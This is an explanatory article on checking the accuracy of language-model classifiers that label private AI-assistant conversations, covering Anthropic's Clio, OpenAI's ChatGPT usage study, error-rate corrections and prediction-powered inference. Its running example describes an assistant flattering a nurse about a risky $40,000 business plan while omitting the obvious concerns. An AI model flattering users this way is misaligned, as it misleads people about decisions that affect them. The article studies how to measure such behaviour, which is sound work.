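# Validating Conversation Classifiers When Privacy Rules Keep Humans from Reading the Logs

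## How private conversations are labelled without anyone reading them

A conversation classifier measures how people use AI assistants. It is a language model with written instructions to give each conversation, or each message, one label from a fixed list, such as work-related or not, harmful or not, or flattering or not. A company can run the classifier over a large sample of private chats, count the labels and publish the totals without publishing any of the chats. There are too many messages for people to do the same job by hand. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, was handling 18 billion messages a week by July 2025.

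Researchers usually measure a classifier's error rate by drawing a random sample of transcripts (the full text of conversations between a user and an assistant), having people read and label them, and comparing those labels with the classifier's. Rules on who may read private chats limit this check, so researchers at AI companies have published percentages about conversations they never saw and have had to look for other evidence that the labels are right.

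### One conversation, from chat to percentage

Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that she wants to quit her job and put $40,000 of savings into a mobile dog-grooming van. She says she has not checked how many groomers already work in her town, and asks for an opinion. The assistant calls the plan inspired, praises her courage and mentions neither the competition nor the savings. Most readers would recognise this as sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or merits support.

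The company wants to know how often this happens when users ask for feedback on a plan. Those conversations are the target population, the private conversations the study makes its claim about. A program draws a random sample from one month's chats, including the nurse's, and the analyst in charge sees the sample size. A screener, a first classifier that takes little compute, then decides which conversations the main classifier examines. Here it checks whether the user wants feedback on a plan, and the analyst sees that 10,000 conversations have passed. A redaction tool then removes or replaces identifying details, such as the names of the town and the hospital. The analyst doesn't see the text before or after this step.

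The main classifier receives the redacted transcript and decides whether the assistant's praise went beyond what the plan deserved. It returns one word, "flattering". The analyst sees that label in a long column, where 1,699 other conversations have the same one. The company publishes the resulting rate, 17 percent.

Nobody in this process has considered whether the van was a good idea. If the classifier labelled ordinary warmth as flattery, the column would look the same. And if the screener missed users who asked for feedback indirectly, their conversations would be missing from the 17 percent and no one could tell.

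Real pipelines vary in the order of these steps and in how much text the analyst sees. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described one in detail.

### How Clio forms categories

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, began by asking what people use it for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that forms its list of topics from the conversations rather than starting with one.

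It begins by extracting facets, which are attributes of a single conversation. A short program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model supplies others, such as the language or the user's request. For the request facet, the model answers a fixed question about what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences. It might summarize the nurse's conversation as a request for feedback on leaving a healthcare job to start a pet-care business. The 2024 version used a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, and all later steps that concern topics use its short summaries.

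A second model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers giving its position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster. They also describe conversations as spread continuously, with few natural breaks, so the border between two neighbouring clusters is partly a product of the method.

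A larger model names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours. The description and name form the cluster summary, which is the only text about the underlying conversations that most analysts ever see. The nurse's chat might now be grouped with several hundred others under a title about feedback on small-business plans.

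A large run yields thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and prompts Claude to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to reflect the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until a manageable number of top categories remains. Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a map and colour it by another facet, for instance to see which topics are unusually common in Japanese. In a run on one million conversations from October 2024, the largest top-level category was web and mobile application development, at just over 10 percent. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

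Such a percentage measures different things depending on how the conversations were sampled. For some analyses, the team sampled conversations directly, which gives short and long chats the same weight. For others, they sampled individual replies by Claude and then kept one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to appear. If flattery builds up over long exchanges, the two methods would give different rates even with a perfect classifier.

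The nurse's conversation also shows a limit of clustering by request. Her cluster records what she wanted but not how the assistant replied, so it doesn't capture the flattery. To study the flattery, an analyst has to add a facet for it, which Clio allows. In their work on safety, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate every conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the rate at which Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged it. Used this way, Clio runs a language-model classifier inside a clustering system.

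### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Because Clio's output is free text, they found it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. They rely instead on four safeguards in sequence.

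Clio instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out names, locations, contact details and any other proper nouns. It then discards any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts, so that one person's hundred chats about an unusual illness cannot become a category. The model that writes the cluster summaries is also told to leave out private details. Finally, an auditing model checks these summaries and removes every cluster whose summary still contains private details.

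To test how well this worked, the team had an automated auditor, also a model, score 5,000 conversations at successive stages, from 1 (identifiable to an individual) to 5 (not identifiable). About 10 percent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counted as containing private information. After summarisation the share fell to about 1.5 percent, and no cluster summary scored below 4. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the auditor sorted private from non-private text correctly 98 percent of the time, although the team had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into real cluster summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could still get through if the layers fail on the same material.

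Each layer also removes information that a person checking the labels would want. The praise is excessive because the nurse had said she had not looked into the competition, but a two-sentence summary of her request could easily omit that remark. Minimum cluster sizes hide rare behaviour, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is of no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Fixed labels for ChatGPT messages

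*How People Use ChatGPT* instead started with categories written in advance. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. It excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts. The sample therefore represents only some ChatGPT users, and they may differ from the rest in ways that matter. For example, people who opt out of training could well be those with the most sensitive things to discuss.

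Privacy Filter, an internal tool built on a language model, first strips identifying details from the text. OpenAI reports that the tool's output largely agrees with human judgement. Classifiers then label the message, most of them running on a small model, GPT-5 mini. One labels whether the message is likely to be part of someone's paid work. Another sorts it into one of 24 kinds of request, such as translation or how-to advice. A third labels whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or just expressing something. The most detailed list of labels, for work activities, has 333 entries.

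A single message is often hard to interpret on its own. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The classifier therefore also receives up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. A separate classifier that estimates how satisfied the user was also receives the next two messages. The team cut every message at 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make a model's labels less consistent. This context is ample for short chats, but in a conversation of sixty messages it may leave out the early message in which the user explained the situation.

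The researchers received only a table of labels. Nobody on the team saw a message, original or redacted, and their software did not display message text, so nobody could open one by accident. They could query data on users' occupations only inside a secure system that withheld any result covering fewer than 100 people. The best-known result, from the classifier for paid work, is that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025.

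Chatterji and colleagues use categories that describe a user's intention. Because no transcript fully reveals intention, they treat each label as the best guess a human reader would make. They checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. Those conversations came from outside the target population.

OpenAI now publishes this kind of study regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) uses messages sent up to September 2026, and OpenAI again says in the method notes that researchers did not view the raw text.

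Clustering can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Clio, for example, found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a yes-or-no classifier for harmful chats would probably have passed every one, but together they revealed a spam operation. Cluster size is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is, however, because several clusters can describe the same behaviour and k-means puts each conversation in only one of them. A fixed category has a written definition, so a reader with access to the transcript can mark each label right or wrong and count the errors, but anything outside the listed categories ends up under "other". A claim such as "17 percent of these conversations contain flattery" needs a fixed category, and the rest of the problem concerns such claims.

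### Who may read a conversation

The rules that companies apply to human reading come in three kinds, and one company can use all of them for different purposes.

Under the strictest rule, no one reads the conversations. The ChatGPT study followed this rule, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that using Clio for research gives employees no access to raw conversations. Abuse detection is starting to work this way too. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system for business customers that looks for abuse across related sessions without letting OpenAI staff see prompts or responses, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026).

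A second arrangement lets a few authorised staff read conversations for stated purposes. Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio for safety work that has no minimum cluster sizes or final audit and links results to individual accounts. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of its Trust and Safety team may open the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also used authorised access to check Clio's accuracy by having people compare 200 conversations with their summaries. OpenAI's current help page on consumer data lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may see user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve model performance unless the user has opted out. OpenAI logs all such access.

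The remaining rule is that people read only what users have permitted them to read. Permission can be a setting. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes how the company handles chats from users who let it use them to improve Claude. The company says it separates the text from the user's identity before any review and limits access to a small number of staff involved in training. Users can also give permission through a single act, such as clicking the thumbs-down button or joining a study. The strength of consent varies a good deal. OpenAI's fourth reason applies to anyone who has not changed a setting, whereas a person who donates a chat history to researchers has decided to do so.

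These rules reflect concerns about privacy, reviewers' welfare, trust and law. People tell assistants about their health, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading chats all day is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's announcement of the system, concedes that some users may find even automated analysis invasive, and that such a tool could be used for improper monitoring. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists rights that users may have depending on where they live, including the rights to have personal data deleted and to restrict its processing. Those rights could also apply to hand-labelled transcripts kept for years to test classifiers.

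Neither company's current policy rules out human reading altogether. OpenAI's US policy lets it de-identify personal data and use it for research, and commits it not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since July 8, 2026, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lets the company use personal data to research AI's effects on society, publish aggregated or de-identified findings, and store the whole conversation when a user rates a reply. Even when users opt out of training, Anthropic will still use conversations that its safety systems flag or that users report. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* gives a five-year retention period for feedback and for chats that users have allowed the company to train on.

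The promise that nobody reads the conversations is therefore largely one that research teams make about their own studies, and it is stricter than the general policies require. Publishing usage statistics is not one of OpenAI's four reasons for accessing conversations, although a study of flattery might qualify as work on model performance. A company could keep the promise for its main analysis and still authorise people to read a small sample to test the classifier, so whether it does is partly its own choice.

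### Measuring a classifier against known labels

A test of a classifier needs a validation set, a collection of conversations whose labels the testers take as correct. Usually the labels come from people who have read the transcripts. Suppose an authorised team could read 100 of the 10,000 conversations in the nurse's study and record which ones truly contain flattery. The counts might be these:

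| | Truly flattering | Not flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Classifier does not flag | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of conversations that truly have the property, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly flattering conversations that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of the other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 81 out of 90, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 17, or about 47 percent, so more than half of the conversations behind the published figure contain no flattery.

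Precision is this low, even though the classifier is right on 80 percent of the flattering conversations and 90 percent of the innocent ones, because the innocent group is nine times as large. Among 100 conversations, the classifier correctly flags 8 of the 10 flattering ones and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 innocent ones. If half of the 100 were flattering and the classifier performed exactly as before, it would flag 40 correctly and 5 wrongly, and precision would rise to 89 percent. A precision figure measured on one collection of conversations therefore may not hold for another.

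Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 89 percent in the table. Accuracy overstates how well a classifier detects uncommon properties, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90 percent.

Kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two labellers, whether two people or a person and a model, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

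kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the classifier and the readers agree on 89 conversations, so observed agreement is 0.89. The classifier flags 17 percent of conversations and the readers flag 10 percent. If each had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have flagged a conversation 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7 percent of the time, and both would have left it unflagged 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7 percent of the time. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, even though it is 90 percent accurate.

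## How labelling errors distort a published rate

In the nurse's study, 10 percent of the conversations were truly flattering, yet the company published 17 percent. The gap is a matter of arithmetic. The published rate adds the correct flags, which depend on sensitivity, to the false flags, which depend on specificity:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

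For the nurse's study this gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17.

Missed cases lower the published rate and false flags raise it, so the errors cancel at only one true rate, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a classifier with 85 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, that rate is 25 percent. The published rate is too high when the true rate is below 25 percent and too low when it is above.

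### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, which grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does the same. A judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect makes the same two kinds of error as a conversation classifier.

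Suppose a classifier flags 9 percent of conversations. The corrected rate then depends on the error rates as follows:

| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 75% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity 85% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity 95% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Specificity affects the estimated true rate much more than sensitivity, which has a modest effect here. At 85 percent sensitivity, lowering specificity by six points changes the estimate from one conversation in 12 to one in 77, even though the published rate is the same. The effect is so large because, as in the nurse's study, conversations without the behaviour far outnumber those with it.

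At 91 percent specificity, false flags alone would account for the whole 9 percent, so the corrected rate is zero. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain that an impossible result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed data at any true rate. One possible reason is that the validation set differs from the population under study. A negative rate is therefore a useful warning, but a plausible rate doesn't prove that the error rates are right.

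Validation sets are also finite, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues analyse a survey of pregnant people in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3 percent, were positive. They correct this figure to 2.4 percent using a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent from a separate validation study. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate. Most of it comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

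Suppose a company runs a classifier on a million conversations and it flags 9 percent as flattering. The company estimates the classifier's sensitivity at 85 percent from 100 conversations that people labelled as flattering, and its specificity at 95 percent from 200 that people labelled as not flattering. The corrected rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 8.6 percent. Running the classifier on ten million more conversations would not noticeably narrow that interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 conversations that people labelled.

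The interval also widens as the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, shrinks. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags conversations equally often whether or not they belong to the category. When J is 0, the correction can't recover the true rate, because the flagged rate would be the same whatever the true rate was.

### Rare labels

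False flags distort a measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In one example, the true rate is 0.1 percent, and the classifier catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent items. The measured rate is then about 0.19 percent, nearly double the true rate, and about half of all flags are false. For this reason, Pinterest tunes its classifier's instructions mainly to reduce false flags.

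Testers can rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence if the classifier labels about 3,000 innocent conversations without a mistake. If it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, the chance that it labels n of them correctly is 0.999^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 2,995 conversations. The rule of three generalizes this result. After n trials without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A single mistake among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

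A classifier that wrongly flags none of 3,000 innocent test conversations could still have a false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent, which would make a true rate of 0.1 percent appear almost twice as high. To show that false flags add no more than a tenth to that true rate, testers would need about 30,000 innocent conversations with none wrongly flagged.

Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about three true cases. Pinterest finds more violating items by scoring each item for risk with a separate model and sampling high-scoring items more often. The analysts then weight each sampled item to offset its chance of selection, so the extra risky items don't inflate the final rate. Dobi and colleagues report that the uneven sampling made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. People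 then check a random part of the same sample. The method works because Pinterest sets the selection probabilities and its reviewers may look at the selected items.

### False differences and false trends

Many published findings compare rates across topics, languages or months. If the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the comparison understates the difference but keeps its direction. With 85 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, true rates of 1 and 5 percent become flagged rates of 5.8 and 9.0 percent, so a rate that is five times as high appears only about one and a half times as high.

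If a classifier's error rates differ between two topics, the published rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose the assistant flatters users in 5 percent of conversations about programming and 5 percent of those about relationships, and the classifier's sensitivity is 85 percent for both. Its specificity is 98 percent for programming but 88 percent for relationships, where it often labels ordinary sympathy as flattery. The flagged rates are then about 6 and 16 percent, and a reader would conclude that the assistant flatters people about their relationships two and a half times as often as about their code.

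Correcting both groups' rates with one shared pair of error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested language-model judges on benchmark questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. A second judge's labels put Gemma 11.5 points behind before correction and 21.8 points behind after it.

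The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The first judge's Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and the real ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the first judge's interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate error rates for each group whenever errors may differ. A company that publishes flattery rates for 20 topics would then need 20 validation sets.

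Labelling errors can also distort a trend, because error rates can change from month to month. This can happen when the company switches the classifier to a new model, a new assistant writes more warmly, or users bring different problems. If the true rate of flattery stays at 5 percent while the classifier's specificity falls from 98 to 95 percent, the published rate rises from about 6 to 9 percent. Running the old and new classifiers on the same stored sample would show the effect of a switch, but not of a change in the conversations. When Pinterest's figures move sharply, its team labels the same items again and sends the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

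Labelling errors are much less likely to explain a large change in a common label. For example, OpenAI found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent in a year. If the true share had stayed at 53 percent, a classifier that began without errors would have had to start mislabelling about 43 percent of work messages to produce that rise, and even a crude test would probably catch that.

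### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

If people may read a random sample of the target population, the simplest estimate is the share of conversations in that sample that are flattering. This is often a better use of their time than measuring the classifier's errors. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected machine estimate is more precise than a direct count with the same number of human labels. At a true rate of 5 percent, a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96 percent on each to meet their condition.

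Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses human and machine labels together. For a rate, the basic version is:

estimate = machine rate in the large sample + average of (human label − machine label) in the small sample

Suppose a classifier flags 9 percent of a million conversations as flattering, and people read a random sample of 500. The classifier flags 47 of the 500, or 9.4 percent, while people find flattery in 25, or 5.0 percent. The classifier's rate in the sample is 4.4 points too high, and subtracting that from 9 percent gives an estimate of 4.6 percent. Classifier bias cancels on average because it affects the full set and the sample equally. The method therefore requires no assumptions about how the classifier works or how accurate it is, although poor classifier labels widen the confidence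 interval.

Poor machine labels can widen the interval. Suppose the classifier caught 21 of the 25 flattering conversations, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 26 others. The interval would extend about 2.1 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.9 points from the human labels alone. To avoid this, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a later version that multiplies every machine label by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 ignores the machine labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight here is about 0.44, which narrows the interval to about 1.5 points either side. Without the classifier, people would have to read about 760 conversations for the same precision, so the million machine labels save them from reading about 260.

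Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to analyses that do more than estimate a rate, such as testing whether flattery becomes more common in longer conversations. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method for social scientists. Conversations that nobody reads keep their machine label. For each conversation that people do read, the method subtracts the machine label from the human label, divides the result by the probability that the conversation would be chosen for human reading, and adds this to the machine label. If people read one conversation in 100, each error they find counts 100 times, because it stands for similar errors in the conversations they did not read. Researchers can then use the adjusted values in place of true labels. They can also sample some groups more heavily than others, for example one in 10 flagged conversations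 and one in 500 of the rest.

The researchers must know each conversation's probability of being read, and none of these probabilities may be zero. A rule that nobody reads private conversations sets them all to zero. Donated chats do not solve this, because users decide whether to share them and some never would. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about prediction-powered inference, which needs some labels from the target population and so cannot be applied directly without them.

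Correcting a published rate with human labels from a different set of conversations can make it badly wrong. Suppose a team builds a validation set in which half the conversations are flattering, and the classifier has 85 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity on it. The classifier flags 45 percent of that set, which is 5 percentage points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the private flagged rate of 9 percent and report 14 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer because it uses only sensitivity and specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues that varied the validation set's base rate, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased. It is therefore the better choice when the validation set comes from another source, provided that the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity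 on the private conversations.

### Carrying measured errors through an analysis

Researchers who study public text can read it and measure labelling errors directly. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents that write more like their owners also reveal more about them on Moltbook, a social platform where agents write the posts and their human owners watch. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled 44,588 posts according to whether they disclosed private information about the owner, such as a job, a city or an illness. It flagged 9,601, of which 6,220 were high confidence and 3,381 medium confidence.

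Two of the researchers read 600 flagged posts and confirmed 463, or 77 percent. Precision was 88 percent for high-confidence flags and 59 percent for medium-confidence ones. Human readers also checked 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures, or 1.7 percent. Luo and colleagues call the 1.7 percent the false negative rate, but it is a share of unflagged posts, not of disclosures. Applied to all 34,987 unflagged posts, it implies about 580 missed disclosures, roughly 7 percent of all disclosures on the platform.

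Luo and colleagues published a rate of 14.0 percent of posts, which counts only high-confidence flags, and described it as conservative. Their own checks support that description. The shares of true disclosures they measured imply about 5,480 among the high-confidence flags, 1,990 among the medium-confidence flags and 580 among the unflagged posts, which together make up about 18 percent of all posts.

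The team then tested whether labelling errors could overturn its main result, that agents one standard deviation closer to their owners in behaviour were 1.3 percentage points more likely to disclose something. It simulated 1,000 datasets by redrawing every label at random. Each high-confidence flag had an 88.0 percent chance of being kept, each medium-confidence flag had a 58.9 percent chance, and each unflagged post had a 1.7 percent chance of being relabelled as a disclosure. For each dataset, the team recalculated which agents had disclosed anything and repeated the statistical analysis. The effect was positive in all 1,000 datasets, averaged about 1.3 points, and was statistically significant in 96.8 percent of them.

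This is good evidence that random mistakes do not explain the result. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that are more common for some agents than others, because the program used the same error rates for every agent. If Claude Haiku wrongly flags more posts by agents that resemble their owners, that alone could create an association, and the simulation would not detect it. The simulation also treats the 1.7 percent as exact, although it is based on six posts. Luo and colleagues could check both problems by reading more posts. A team working with private conversations could run the same simulation, but it would need another source for the error rates.

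### Borrowed error rates

Using error rates measured elsewhere depends on the transport assumption, which is that the sensitivity and specificity measured on a validation set also hold in the target population. Lee and colleagues justify a version of this assumption on the grounds that the same model with the same instructions usually labels both sets. They also recognise that other features of a text, such as its length or style, may affect the labels.

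A classifier's sensitivity can differ between the validation set and the private conversations even if it handles each kind of conversation the same way in both. Suppose it catches 95 percent of blatant flattery and 55 percent of subtle flattery. Its sensitivity is 85 percent in a validation set where three quarters of the flattery is blatant, but 65 percent in private conversations where only a quarter is. Specificity can shift in the same way if the private conversations contain more ordinary warmth than the validation set, and for an uncommon behaviour that would distort the published rate more than a shift in sensitivity.

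Researchers can adjust for such differences if they can measure them. They could calculate a separate error rate for each language or topic, then weight each rate by how common that language or topic is in the private data. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) treats a related case, in which the comments people labelled differ from the ones they didn't label. But adjusting for topic doesn't remove other differences, such as the mix of blatant and subtle flattery. To adjust for that mix, researchers would already have to know how much subtle flattery the private conversations contain.

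Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a similar kind of borrowing. They asked language-model judges how confident they were that an answer was correct, fitted a formula on one task to turn the stated confidence into a realistic probability, and applied it to another task. They did this 1,176 times across 13 judges and 8 kinds of task. They also proved that no method can guarantee well-calibrated probabilities on a new task without either labels from that task or further assumptions, because two sets of texts can look the same and receive the same scores while their true labels differ.

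In the experiments, a formula borrowed from another task did harm in 34 percent of transfers, compared with 9 percent for a simpler formula fitted to just 16 labels from the new task. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Most of the judges were small models, each task had only 40 items, and confidence scores are not yes-or-no labels, so these percentages may not apply to a company's classifier. They do suggest that even a few authorised readings could be valuable.

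Without such readings, a company can publish a range of possible true rates. Edwards and colleagues recommend repeating the correction over all plausible values of sensitivity and specificity and discarding combinations that give impossible rates. For a flagged rate of 9 percent, sensitivities from 75 to 95 percent and specificities from 92 to 98 percent give true rates between 1.1 and 9.6 percent. The range is only as credible as the reasons for the limits set on sensitivity and specificity. For instance, laboratory tests on easy examples would be a weak reason to exclude a specificity of 92 percent.

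Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without outside evidence about the labels' accuracy, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because a classifier whose labels had nothing to do with the truth could have produced the same data. Asking several models, or the same model several times, does not remove the problem. Older statistical methods infer error rates from how often labellers agree, but they usually assume that labellers make mistakes independently, whereas language models share training data and may share mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when there were few human labels and the model barely separated the two classes, a method built on repeated judgments sometimes got the direction of the separation wrong.

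Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity are enough to give worst-case bounds:

lowest true rate = (flagged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest true rate = flagged rate / minimum sensitivity

The lower bound is the true rate if the classifier catches every true case and makes as many false flags as the minimum specificity allows. The upper bound is the true rate if it makes no false flags and misses as many true cases as the minimum sensitivity allows. Chen and colleagues prove that yes-or-no labels cannot give a narrower interval without further evidence. For a flagged rate of 9 percent, a minimum sensitivity of 75 percent and a minimum specificity of 92 percent, the true rate lies between 1.1 and 12 percent. If the company cannot show that specificity is above 91 percent, the lower bound is zero, because false flags alone could produce the published 9 percent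 even if there were no flattery.

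## What summaries and small authorised readings can check

To check a label, someone has to compare it with the conversation or a text derived from it. In Clio, models write summaries from transcripts, cluster titles from summaries, and broader categories from cluster titles. Each step can introduce errors, and a checker usually has to read that step's input to find them.

Suppose the summary of the nurse's request ends up in a cluster titled "Give feedback on small-business plans". Someone who reads only the summary and the title can confirm that they match, but can't tell what the summary left out. If the model had misread her message and written that she already ran the business, the title would still match, and only someone with the transcript could find the mistake.

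Summaries are sensitive too, so a company may not want many people reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on 100 invented medical chats. With Claude models, 49 percent of the summaries still gave the patient's disease and 22 percent gave the patient's age, despite an instruction to leave out identifying information. Anthropic keeps individual summaries in a restricted environment and releases only cluster-level results, so only authorised staff can compare titles with summaries.

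### The manual review of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues had people check each step. For the first, the reviewers read 200 real conversations beside the summaries that Claude had written, and judged whether each summary accurately reflected the exchange. Half of the conversations were a random sample from Anthropic's free and Pro plans. The other half came from conversations whose last turn had set off the company's automated safety tools. The results for all the steps were:

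| Step | What a checker has to read | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a conversation | Transcript | 93% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Titling a cluster | Summaries | 99% accurate | 96% accurate |
| Titling a broader category | Cluster titles | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
| Rating harm from 1 to 5 | Transcript | Rank correlation with people of 0.84, both halves together | |

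The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. If one of the requests was harmful, the model usually kept that one and left out others. This may be why the flagged half did better, but with only 100 conversations in each half, the five-point gap could also be due to chance.

The 93 percent accuracy also comes from a small random sample. With 100 conversations, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 86 to 97 percent, so between 3 and 14 percent of ordinary conversations could have a faulty summary. Tamkin and colleagues also report a combined accuracy of 96 percent, but that would describe Claude's users only if half of their conversations set off a safety tool.

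A summary can pass this test and still be useless for studying flattery. "The user asked for feedback on a business plan" accurately reflects the nurse's exchange but leaves out how the assistant replied. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for outside researchers who work with Clio's output, warns that the original accuracy figures cover only conversation topics. Nobody had validated Clio's judgments of how the assistant behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the figures for clusters based on those judgments. The review therefore provides no accuracy figure for a cluster about flattery.

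Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader categories. On average, 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock being placed in a cluster about business case studies. Among the flagged conversations, most of the inaccurate titles were too vague about the type of harm.

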